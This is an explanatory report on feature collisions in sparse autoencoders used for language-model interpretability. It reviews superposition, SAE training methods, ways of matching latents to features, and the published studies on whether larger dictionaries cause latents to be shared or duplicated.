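# Feature Collisions in Large Sparse Autoencoders and the Evidence That Scaling Causes Them

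## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and what a feature collision is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity readable. It takes a vector of activations, the list of numbers in the model at one point in its processing, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry stands for one thing the model represents, such as French text, a particular city or a bug in code. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by studying its internal parts.

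Dictionary entries do not always match subjects one to one. One entry may respond to two unrelated subjects, or several entries may respond to the same one, and people use "feature collision" loosely for both. Dictionaries have grown to millions of entries, which raises the question of whether growth causes collisions, removes them or only makes them easier to find. The answer depends on what an SAE does, why people wanted large ones and what counts as a collision.

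### Superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output, carries information between layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of hidden units that researchers call neurons. Early interpretability researchers examined neurons one at a time and repeatedly found polysemantic ones, which respond to several apparently unrelated things.

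Superposition became the leading explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, describe it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model represents, for instance "is written in French", and the number of dimensions is the length of the activation vector. In the simplest account each feature has a value, which is zero when the property is absent, and a direction. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions w, each scaled by its feature's value f:

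h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others, which is called interference.

A small example shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose three features in a two-dimensional space have the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length one. If only the second feature is present, with value 5, the activation vector is (−3, 4). The reading for each feature is the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which is the sum of the pairwise products of their numbers. The three readings are −3, 5 and −1.4. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative numbers to zero, turns them into 0, 5 and 0, the correct values for all three features.

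If the first feature is present at 6 and the second at 5, the vector is (3, 4), and the same procedure yields 3, 1.4 and 0. It picks the right two features but understates both badly. So the trick works when few features are present at once and degrades as more appear together.

How many features a network can store also depends on how they are read back. Shi and colleagues explain that when two features share a single dimension, a ReLU reading recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear map that must read back every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number present at once. Sparse optimization, which searches for a short list of directions that adds up to the vector, can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. This search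 would have succeeded in the example above, because the first two directions, with values 6 and 5, are the only pair that can add up to (3, 4) with positive values.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features might lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each of the two neurons responds to both features, but the features do not overlap and a rotation separates them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, requiring that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

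### Encoding and decoding

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE has to learn them from activation vectors alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, write the baseline version as two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and the b terms are learned offsets. Each number in z belongs to one unit of the SAE. In *Gemma Scope*, which describes Google DeepMind's first public collection of SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call these units latents to distinguish them from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. Earlier papers often used "feature" for both, but the distinction matters here because a collision is a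 mismatch between latents and features.

Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width.

The two-dimensional example is a small SAE if the three directions are the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and all offsets are zero. The input (3, 4) encodes to z = (3, 1.4, 0), which decodes to 3 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 1.12). The reconstruction error is the squared distance between input and output, 0.84² + 2.88² = 9.0, compared with a squared length of 25 for the input. Two latents are active for this input. The average number of active latents over many inputs is called L0, and "sparse" means that L0 is low.

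Training adjusts the weights to reduce reconstruction error. If that were the only objective, many latents would activate on every input. Researchers commonly prevent this in three ways.

The oldest method adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty discourages activity, but it also shrinks the activations that remain. Suppose an input consists of one feature at value 5, and a latent points exactly along it. The loss for an activation of z is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 4.5 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues criticize L1 for this shrinkage and for being an imperfect approximation of L0.

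TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so the experimenter sets L0 directly. With k = 1, the miniature SAE would keep only the 3 for the input (3, 4), reconstruct (3, 0) and incur an error of 16. JumpReLU, the method used in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroing activations below it and leaving those above it unchanged. The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets this number vary from token to token, so a complicated passage can use more of the dictionary than a simple one. JumpReLU is harder to train because the number of active latents changes in steps as a threshold moves. This leaves no ordinary gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues had to approximate one.

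Latents that never or almost never fire are called dead, and they were a serious obstacle to large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues, who counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, found that up to 90% were dead without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE. To do this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, much as in the miniature example, and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

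The cosine similarity of two vectors compares their directions. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the miniature SAE, the first decoder direction has a cosine of −0.6 with each of the others. Two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine near 1 add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, so they may be redundant. But decoder directions don't show when latents fire, and two latents with similar directions can fire on quite different inputs.

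### Why dictionaries became large

The argument for large dictionaries comes from superposition. If a model holds more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary needs more latents than the model has dimensions to give every feature its own latent. Nobody knows how many more, because the number of features in the model is unknown and may not be a definite number, so the experimenter has to choose the dictionary size. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a system with capabilities as broad as GPT-4's must need a very large number of sparse features, so they built a very large dictionary.

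SAEs grew quickly after 2023, when researchers showed that they could extract readable features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A major worry at the time, according to Anthropic (2024), was that the method might not scale to state-of-the-art models. Within eight months the company had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, though Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of them were alive. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. Both SAEs were trained on proprietary models. OpenAI published a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary but released the SAEs themselves only for open models such as the much smaller GPT-2.

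The dictionaries that outsiders can download are smaller. Gemma Scope, also from 2024, goes up to 2²⁰ latents, about a million, on Google's open Gemma 2 models. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and Lieberum and colleagues remark in passing that many of these probably overlap. The SAEs cover every layer of several models, so much of the overlap would be the same concept appearing at many layers, which is not a defect in any one dictionary. For one layer in each of two models, Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs at seven widths, doubling from 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) to 2²⁰.

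Later public suites have not included wider SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the widest again have about a million latents. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes an SAE with about 128,000 latents for a 30-billion-parameter model. Since 2024, public work has gone into covering more models and more layers.

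Gao and colleagues reported that their measures of latent quality generally improved as they added latents. They tested whether single latents tracked known properties, whether simple patterns could explain when a latent fired, and whether removing a latent had a narrow effect on the model's predictions. The results are evidence in favour of large dictionaries, but these tests do not count collisions. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

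### The 2026 dispute over superposition

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that a learned dictionary may be unnecessary if neurons are readable as they stand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

The broadest challenge came in October from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped with some of the research that popularized superposition, but now argues that the field misread its founding examples. One was a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reexamined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination back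 out. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

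A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single functional role or one dominant role, though the study acknowledges that some are polysemantic. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" in passages about the biblical Gospel writer and also in passages about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its inputs seem unrelated, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

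The pseudonymous *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disagrees, based on repeating the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but more neurons in total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A description in neurons therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable.

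Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. This distinction matters for SAEs because the Goodfire and Anthropic findings are about MLP neurons, while many SAEs, including all the million-latent ones in Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, read the residual stream. The dispute therefore does not remove the rationale for those dictionaries, but it makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model holds fewer distinct features than the builders of large dictionaries assumed. A very wide SAE would then have spare latents.

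### Three kinds of collision

"Collision" has no agreed meaning in work on SAEs. It is clearest to define it as a failure of an ideal in which each feature has exactly one latent, each latent represents one feature, and each latent has a verbal label that fits only that latent. Any of these three conditions can fail. The failures have no standard names, so the names below are this report's own.

A *shared-latent collision* occurs when one latent serves two or more distinct features, so its firing doesn't show which of them is present. A *duplicate-latent collision* occurs when two or more latents serve the same feature, so watching or removing one of them misses the cases that the others handle. A *shared-label collision* occurs when distinct latents receive the same verbal explanation, which may not be a fault in the SAE. Another language model usually writes the labels from passages where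 the latent fires, and its descriptions tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method rewarded coverage far more than precision. They add that this kind of error gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, which is a reason to expect more shared labels in larger dictionaries even where the latents are distinct.

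This invented example contains all three. Suppose a model has features for French text, German text and the sea, with perpendicular directions, and an SAE has four latents. The table gives the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and each latent's decoder direction. The bottom row gives the label an automatic labeller wrote for each latent.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
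|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.71 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| German text | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The sea | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Label | foreign-language text | the sea | harbours | foreign-language text |

Here, a latent serves a feature if the cosine between them is at least 0.7. Latent 1 serves both French and German, which is a shared-latent collision. Latents 2 and 3 both serve the sea, which is a duplicate-latent collision, and the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.96. Latent 4 points partly towards German and otherwise towards something outside the list, so it serves none of the three features. It has the same label as latent 1, which is a shared-label collision, although the cosine between their directions is only about 0.42. Latents 2 and 3 are near-copies with different labels, so a search for duplicates by label alone would miss them.

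A high threshold for matching latents to features can hide shared latents. When features are perpendicular, the squares of a latent's cosines with them add up to at most 1, so no latent can have a cosine above 0.71 with two of them. Researchers who require a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9 for a match will never find a latent shared between perpendicular features, however many such latents exist.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine what counts as two features. A translator would treat French and German as distinct, but someone studying how a model separates English from everything else may treat them as one category. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about neurons, noting that whether someone calls a unit polysemantic can depend on what they consider a single concept. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the experimenter plants the feature directions, but in a real language model every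 count of shared latents depends on a judgement about which features are distinct.

### Greedy and one-to-one matching

Counting collisions requires pairing features with latents, and the choice of pairing method can hide collisions. Greedy matching gives each feature its best-scoring latent, even if another feature already has it. In the example, French and German both go to latent 1 and the sea goes to latent 2, so the collision is visible.

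One-to-one matching assigns each feature a different latent, choosing the pairing with the highest total score. French keeps latent 1, German moves to latent 4, and the sea keeps latent 2. The number of shared latents is zero, as it would be for any dictionary, because the rule forbids sharing. The only sign of the problem is that German's score falls from 0.71 to 0.60, which lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.77. A reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that the same latent responds to both French and German.

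Greedy matching can mislead too, because it always returns a latent, even for a feature that the SAE has missed entirely, and that latent may be another feature's. An apparent collision can therefore be a missing feature, so greedy matches need a minimum score before they count. Greedy matching from features to latents also overlooks duplicates, such as latent 3, which never appears in the result above. Matching in reverse, from each latent to its best feature, reveals the duplicates, since latents 2 and 3 both match the sea.

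One of the tests by Gao and colleagues is greedy in this sense. For each of 61 yes-or-no properties, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent and recorded the best score. The same latent can score best for more than one property. Counting how often this happened would measure sharing, but they reported the average of the best scores, which can improve while sharing continues.

Dictionary width affects both methods. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so one-to-one matching will tend to find a better second choice for a displaced feature such as German, even if latent 1 is as mixed as before. Greedy matching will assign two features to the same latent less often, simply because there are more latents. If 1,000 features were each matched to a random latent, about 30 pairs would share a latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and fewer than one pair on average would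 in a dictionary of 1,048,576.

### When a collision is a failure of scale

The claim that scaling causes collisions has a strong form, in which the collision rate rises with dictionary size, and a weak form, in which the rate does not fall as the dictionary grows. Either result counts as a scaling-related failure only if sparsity, training and data stay the same across sizes. The weak form matters because people built large dictionaries so that each feature could have its own latent, and a flat rate means that the extra latents are not achieving this.

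A raw count of collisions at a single dictionary size is not evidence for either the weak or the strong form of the claim. Suppose researchers test 1,000 features in a dictionary of a million latents and find that 300 of them share a latent. If the count at 16,000 latents had been 600, the larger size would have helped. A count of 300 at the smaller size would fit the weak form, and a count of 100 would fit the strong form.

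Collision counts from dictionaries of different sizes can be misleading unless they are converted into rates. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs of latents, and one of 1,048,576 contains about 550 billion. If the same fraction of pairs were near-copies in both, the larger dictionary would have about 4,000 times as many. A better measure is the share of latents that have at least one near-copy. For shared latents, the natural measure is the share of tested features that share a latent with another feature.

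Existing SAEs of different widths mostly differ in other ways too, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. In Gemma Scope, the narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the million-latent ones on 16 billion. The wide dictionaries had four times the data for 64 times the latents, or a sixteenth as much text per latent. A difference in collisions between the two could therefore come from width or from having less training data per latent. Dead latents also complicate the comparison, since an SAE with 34 million latents, of which 12 million are alive, should be counted as having 12 million for this comparison. Sparsity is easier to hold steady. TopK fixes it exactly, and for Gemma Scope 2 McDougall and colleagues used a penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target. For four layers of each model, they released residual-stream SAEs at four widths, from 16,000 latents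 to a million, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Other researchers can use these to compare widths at a nearly constant L0, although repeat runs from different random starting points are available for only one combination of width and L0.

How much the strong and weak forms matter also depends on the type of collision. Once a dictionary has more live latents than the model has features, the extra latents can duplicate existing ones or divide a feature into narrower cases (splitting). A specific latent can also take over some of a general latent's cases, so that the general one no longer fires on them (absorption). Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure. Some increase in duplicates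 is therefore almost unavoidable at great width, and the open question is at what width it begins. Shared latents can occur in a narrow dictionary because it may have to blend part of a correlated feature into a latent meant for something else (hedging). A dictionary with latents to spare doesn't have this constraint, so a shared-latent rate that held steady or rose with width would need another explanation.

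## One latent that responds to several concepts

The simplest test of whether dictionary size matters is to count the latents that respond to two clearly distinct meanings, then repeat the count in a larger dictionary. Words with two senses provide suitable pairs of meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) ran this comparison on GPT-2 SAEs with 32,768 and 131,072 latents and found almost the same proportion of latents that responded to both meanings at each size.

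### Two senses of a word at two dictionary sizes

Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of English sentences annotated with word senses. For each word, they chose two senses far apart in WordNet, a hierarchical database of word senses. One example is "bank" as a financial institution and as the edge of a river. A narrow dictionary can merge a general feature with a specific one nested inside it, but senses this far apart are not nested. Each sense had at least five example sentences, and about ten on average.

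A latent counted as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. It counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and Cohen's d was below 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If a latent's activation averages 4.0 on the financial sentences and 3.4 on the river sentences, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.3 and the latent is sense-blind. If the averages were 4.0 and 1.0, d would be 1.5 and the latent would distinguish the senses well.

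The collision ratio is the share of active latents that are sense-blind. The table gives this ratio and the average numbers of active and sense-blind latents per word at the five layers that Ait Hou and Hwa tested.

| Layer | Ratio, 32k | Ratio, 128k | Blind, 32k | Blind, 128k | Active, 32k | Active, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 33.6 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% | 7.4 | 7.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
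| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |

The ratios are somewhat higher than those calculated directly from the counts beside them, presumably because they are averages of a separate ratio for each word. The average ratio over the five layers is 26.3% in the smaller dictionaries and 27.6% in the larger ones.

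If the extra latents had separated the senses, the ratio should have fallen. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that a larger dictionary does not solve the problem, which at face value is the weak form of the scaling claim. Their results give little support to the strong form, because the ratio rose at four layers and fell at one, but five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

The counts make large dictionaries look less bad than the ratios do. At layer 11, the number of sense-blind latents fell by a quarter. At layer 8, where the ratio rose most, the number fell slightly, from 2.7 to 2.6, and the ratio rose because the number of active latents fell from 18.6 to 15.2. Splitting could produce this pattern. A latent that fires on "bank" only in sentences about mortgages may fire in fewer than 30% of the financial sentences and drop out of the count, while a broad latent stays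 in it. The ratio can therefore rise with width even when the larger dictionary has no additional sense-blind latents.

Small samples also make the classification less reliable. With ten sentences per sense, a latent that responds equally to both senses will still show a d above 0.5 for more than a quarter of words. A latent with a true d of 1 will fall below 0.5 about one time in seven. These errors affect both dictionaries, so they are unlikely to create a difference between them, but they could hide one.

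### Word forms as features

Ait Hou and Hwa infer that many units respond to the form of a word, whatever it means in context, so they do not think that most of these latents merge two concepts. Their main experiment measured how similar the activity of MLP neurons was for pairs of sentences, in nine models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the activity overlapped more for sentences that used the same word in different senses than for sentences that used different words with the same meaning.

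A latent for the word "bank" would then represent one feature, the word form, which has two meanings in English, so it would not meet the definition of a shared-latent collision. A perfect dictionary might contain one latent for the word form, one for the financial sense and one for the river sense. All three would count as active for "bank", but only the word-form latent would respond to both senses, so the collision ratio would be one in three at any dictionary size. Two perfect dictionaries of different sizes could therefore produce the same ratio, well above zero.

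GPT-2's reading order may also contribute. It reads from left to right, so its activations at a word reflect only the text up to that point. In "The bank was muddy after the flood", nothing before "bank" indicates its sense, and no SAE could recover a distinction the model has not yet made. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the influence of word form on neurons declined more steeply with depth in BERT and ELECTRA, which read the text on both sides of a word.

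The word-form explanation also has limits. It suits a latent that fires on one ambiguous word, but the example Ait Hou and Hwa examine most closely is different.

### Latents active on a large share of inputs

Latent 5132, in the 32k SAE at layer 8, is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes lexical form, but these words have no form in common. The latent fires on nearly half of all tokens, with an activation density of 47.488% on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents. Its automatic label there is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is far too narrow for a latent that fires so often. The page lists no example activations to support the label.

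Density alone could account for the figure of 232 words. A latent that fired at random on 47.5% of inputs, always at the same strength, would also be sense-blind for many words. With ten sentences per sense, the share would be about 53% if the latent had to pass the 30% threshold for both senses, and about 69% if one sense were enough. Latent 5132 was sense-blind for 57%, so its score can be explained without assuming that it merges concepts or responds to word forms.

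This one latent also accounts for about a fifth of its layer's count. It contributes 232/407, or 0.57, of the average of 2.7 sense-blind latents per word. A few more like it could account for most of the rest.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give reasons in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* to doubt that a larger dictionary would eliminate such latents. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore seem to follow something the language model does on much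 of its input, which a larger dictionary would still have to represent.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A latent that tracks position will fire for both senses of almost any word without meaningfully combining them.

Some dense latents appear to mark whatever topic is current. In one text, one of two layer 12 latents with opposite directions fired on casino facts and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, they fired on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. The second model answered "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in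 71% when they came from other texts. Such a latent may have a single role even though the passages where it fires cover several unrelated concepts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that these latents represent some general property that is hard to interpret. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would be real collisions.

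If both GPT-2 dictionaries contain similar dense latents, those latents would raise the collision ratio at both sizes. The published ratios combine dense latents with latents for particular words, so they do not show how much each kind contributes.

### How comparable the dictionaries were

Both of Ait Hou and Hwa's sets of dictionaries come from OpenAI, as Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* confirms for the smaller set. Neuronpedia lists the 128k SAEs as TopK dictionaries trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in contexts of 64 tokens, and gives the same settings for a 32k SAE from that release which reads MLP outputs. Neither these listings nor Ait Hou and Hwa give k or the number of tokens each SAE was trained on. The numbers of active latents are close, at 33.6 and 31.5 in layer 0, so a large difference in k is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

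There was also only one SAE of each size at each layer. Two SAEs of the same size, trained from different random starting points, might differ by several percentage points. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the change from 17.7% to 22.4% at layer 8 exceeds ordinary variation. Two sizes are also too few to show the shape of the trend. The ratio might have fallen steeply up to 32,768 latents and then levelled off. Ait Hou and Hwa found ratios of 19 to 36% in 65k SAEs, but those were trained on a different model, Pythia-410M, so they don't show how the ratio changes with size in this one.

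Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), however, found less overlap between concepts in a larger SAE on all five datasets they used. Their paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each concept in a dataset, such as each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation, then measured how far the lists for all the concepts overlapped. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the model's own neurons and 18% in the smaller SAE.

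The two dictionaries differed in sparsity, with an L0 of 116 in the smaller and 93 in the larger. Splitting could also reduce the overlap. If a larger dictionary replaces one noun latent with ten narrower ones, these can displace general latents from the noun list, even if the general latents still respond to every part of speech.

Fereidouni and colleagues also scored how well each latent's activation strengths separate the concepts, where 1 means complete separation. The average score rose with width on every dataset, for example from 0.621 to 0.680 on DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories. But a latent scores 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, and a latent that fires rarely is more likely to fire on only one category by chance. The average latent fires on about 0.14% of tokens in the larger SAE, compared with 0.71% in the smaller one, so part of the increase may come from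 latents firing less often.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of SAE sizes on GPT-2, from 8 to 128 times the model's 768 dimensions, or about 6,000 to 98,000 latents. The test used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. An SAE was correct on a pair if its most active latent was the same for both sentences when the meanings matched, or different when they didn't. Accuracy rose with size and levelled off at around 64 times the model's dimensions, or 49,000 latents.

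Minegishi and colleagues held the L1 penalty constant as width changed, but this does not hold L0 constant, so sparsity may have changed too. Their test also considers only the most active latent, so an SAE can pass if that latent separates the senses, even when several weaker ones do not. The gain they found is therefore compatible with the flat ratio that Ait Hou and Hwa found, because a larger dictionary could improve the strongest latent and still contain the same few latents that do not separate the senses.

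### Opposite directions, and the difference between reading and writing

All these tests depend on when a latent fires. Researchers also match latents to features by the cosine between their directions, and the two methods can disagree. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this disagreement in a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, dropping the ten least important and representing the other 22 in superposition. Bal trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents and k = 4 on the 8-dimensional activations, then matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine.

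Each of the 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For two of them, the matching latent never fired in 500 trials with the feature present, although the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. One of these was feature 8, whose match, latent 78, was also the match for feature 1 and fired every time feature 1 appeared.

The two features point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. A latent can therefore have a cosine with an absolute value near 1 with both features but respond to only one. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the features have directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a latent has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder column. If the first feature is present at value 5, the encoder computes 5 and the latent fires. If the second is present at 5, the activation vector is (−5, 0), the encoder computes −5, and the ReLU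 turns this into zero.

Bal checked each match by intervening on its latent. In the ablation check, only the chosen feature is present. Bal set the matched latent to zero, decoded the result, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in all the others. This ratio is the specificity, and a value near 1 means the intervention disturbed everything about equally. For feature 1, the specificity of latent 78 was 535. For feature 8, it was exactly zero because the latent was already off when only that feature was present.

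For the steering check, Bal started with the feature absent, forced the latent to a fixed value with the sign the match called for, and measured how much the feature's output rose relative to the other features' outputs. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value produced feature 8 with a specificity of 310. A ReLU SAE never produces a negative activation itself, but its decoder can still use one.

Bal therefore distinguishes reading a feature, which depends on the encoder, from writing it, which depends on the decoder. Latent 78 is useless for detecting feature 8 but works well for inserting it.

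When latent 78 fires, feature 1 is present and feature 8 is not the cause, so a shared match of this kind is not a collision in the sense of an ambiguous signal. Bal infers that the SAE learned one latent for each pair of opposite features, but the match doesn't prove that feature 8 has no latent of its own. Because the search ignored signs, it would have chosen latent 78 over a second latent with a cosine of +0.999 to feature 8. Matching with signs would show whether such a latent exists. In trained language models, Sun and colleagues found that dense latents often come in pairs, with one latent for each of two opposite directions.

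The SAE had almost six latents for each represented feature, so having too few latents does not explain the shared match. Bal expects better training to make such matches look even more precise, because the latent would follow the shared line more closely.

The paper's abstract makes the more alarming claim that, in a deliberately degraded SAE with k = 13, up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold have latents that never fire. That figure comes from an earlier run and is a share of all 22 matches, although only about 11% of the features passed the threshold in that run. In Bal's rerun, 18 features passed, and 3 of them, all from pairs of opposite features, had latents that never fired.

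### Eight unrelated concepts matched to one latent

Bal then applied the method to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes its training. The SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 times the model's 768 dimensions, and Neuronpedia lists the same number. All the latents were alive, and L0 was about 65.

Bal had to estimate the feature directions in GPT-2. For each of 83 concepts, including astronomy, beekeeping and law, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not about it, then used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Because these estimates are rough, Bal lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.50. Only seven concepts reached it, and the latent matched to one of them never fired.

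In these intervention checks, unlike the earlier ones, Bal put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's scores for words related to the concept. The median ablation specificity of the seven matches was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 5.34), compared with 134 for the toy SAE with k = 4. Even the latents that passed the threshold had little effect specific to their concepts.

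Some concepts collided by sharing the same nearest-matching latent. Latent 14149 was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Two other latents were each the nearest match for five concepts, and another for four.

Chance can't explain these collisions if every latent is equally likely to be a match. The 83 concepts form 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 pairs. If concepts were matched at random to the 24,576 latents, the expected number of pairs sharing a latent would be 3,403 / 24,576, or about 0.14. The eight concepts at latent 14149 make 28 pairs, and the other three latents add 10, 10 and 6. The total of 54 is about 390 times the expected number.

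But latents are not equally likely to match, and two features of the method could produce an excess without any merged concepts. The first is a component shared by all the estimated directions. If the positive prompts all concern specialist subjects and the others do not, each difference will include a general direction for specialist writing. If this general direction has a cosine of 0.5 with every concept direction, a latent that points along it will match every concept at 0.5. Suppose a latent for astronomy is perpendicular to the general direction and has a cosine of 0.5 with the part of the estimate specific to astronomy. Its cosine with the whole estimate is only 0.87 × 0.5, or 0.43. The general latent would be the nearest match for astronomy, and could be for many other concepts too.

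A common component of this kind would give matches of the same sign, but latent 14149's matches had both signs. Sampling noise could explain this. An average of eight prompts is imprecise, and the error is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Two small sets of prompts will often differ along such a direction by chance, with either sign, so a latent that points along it will match many unrelated concepts.

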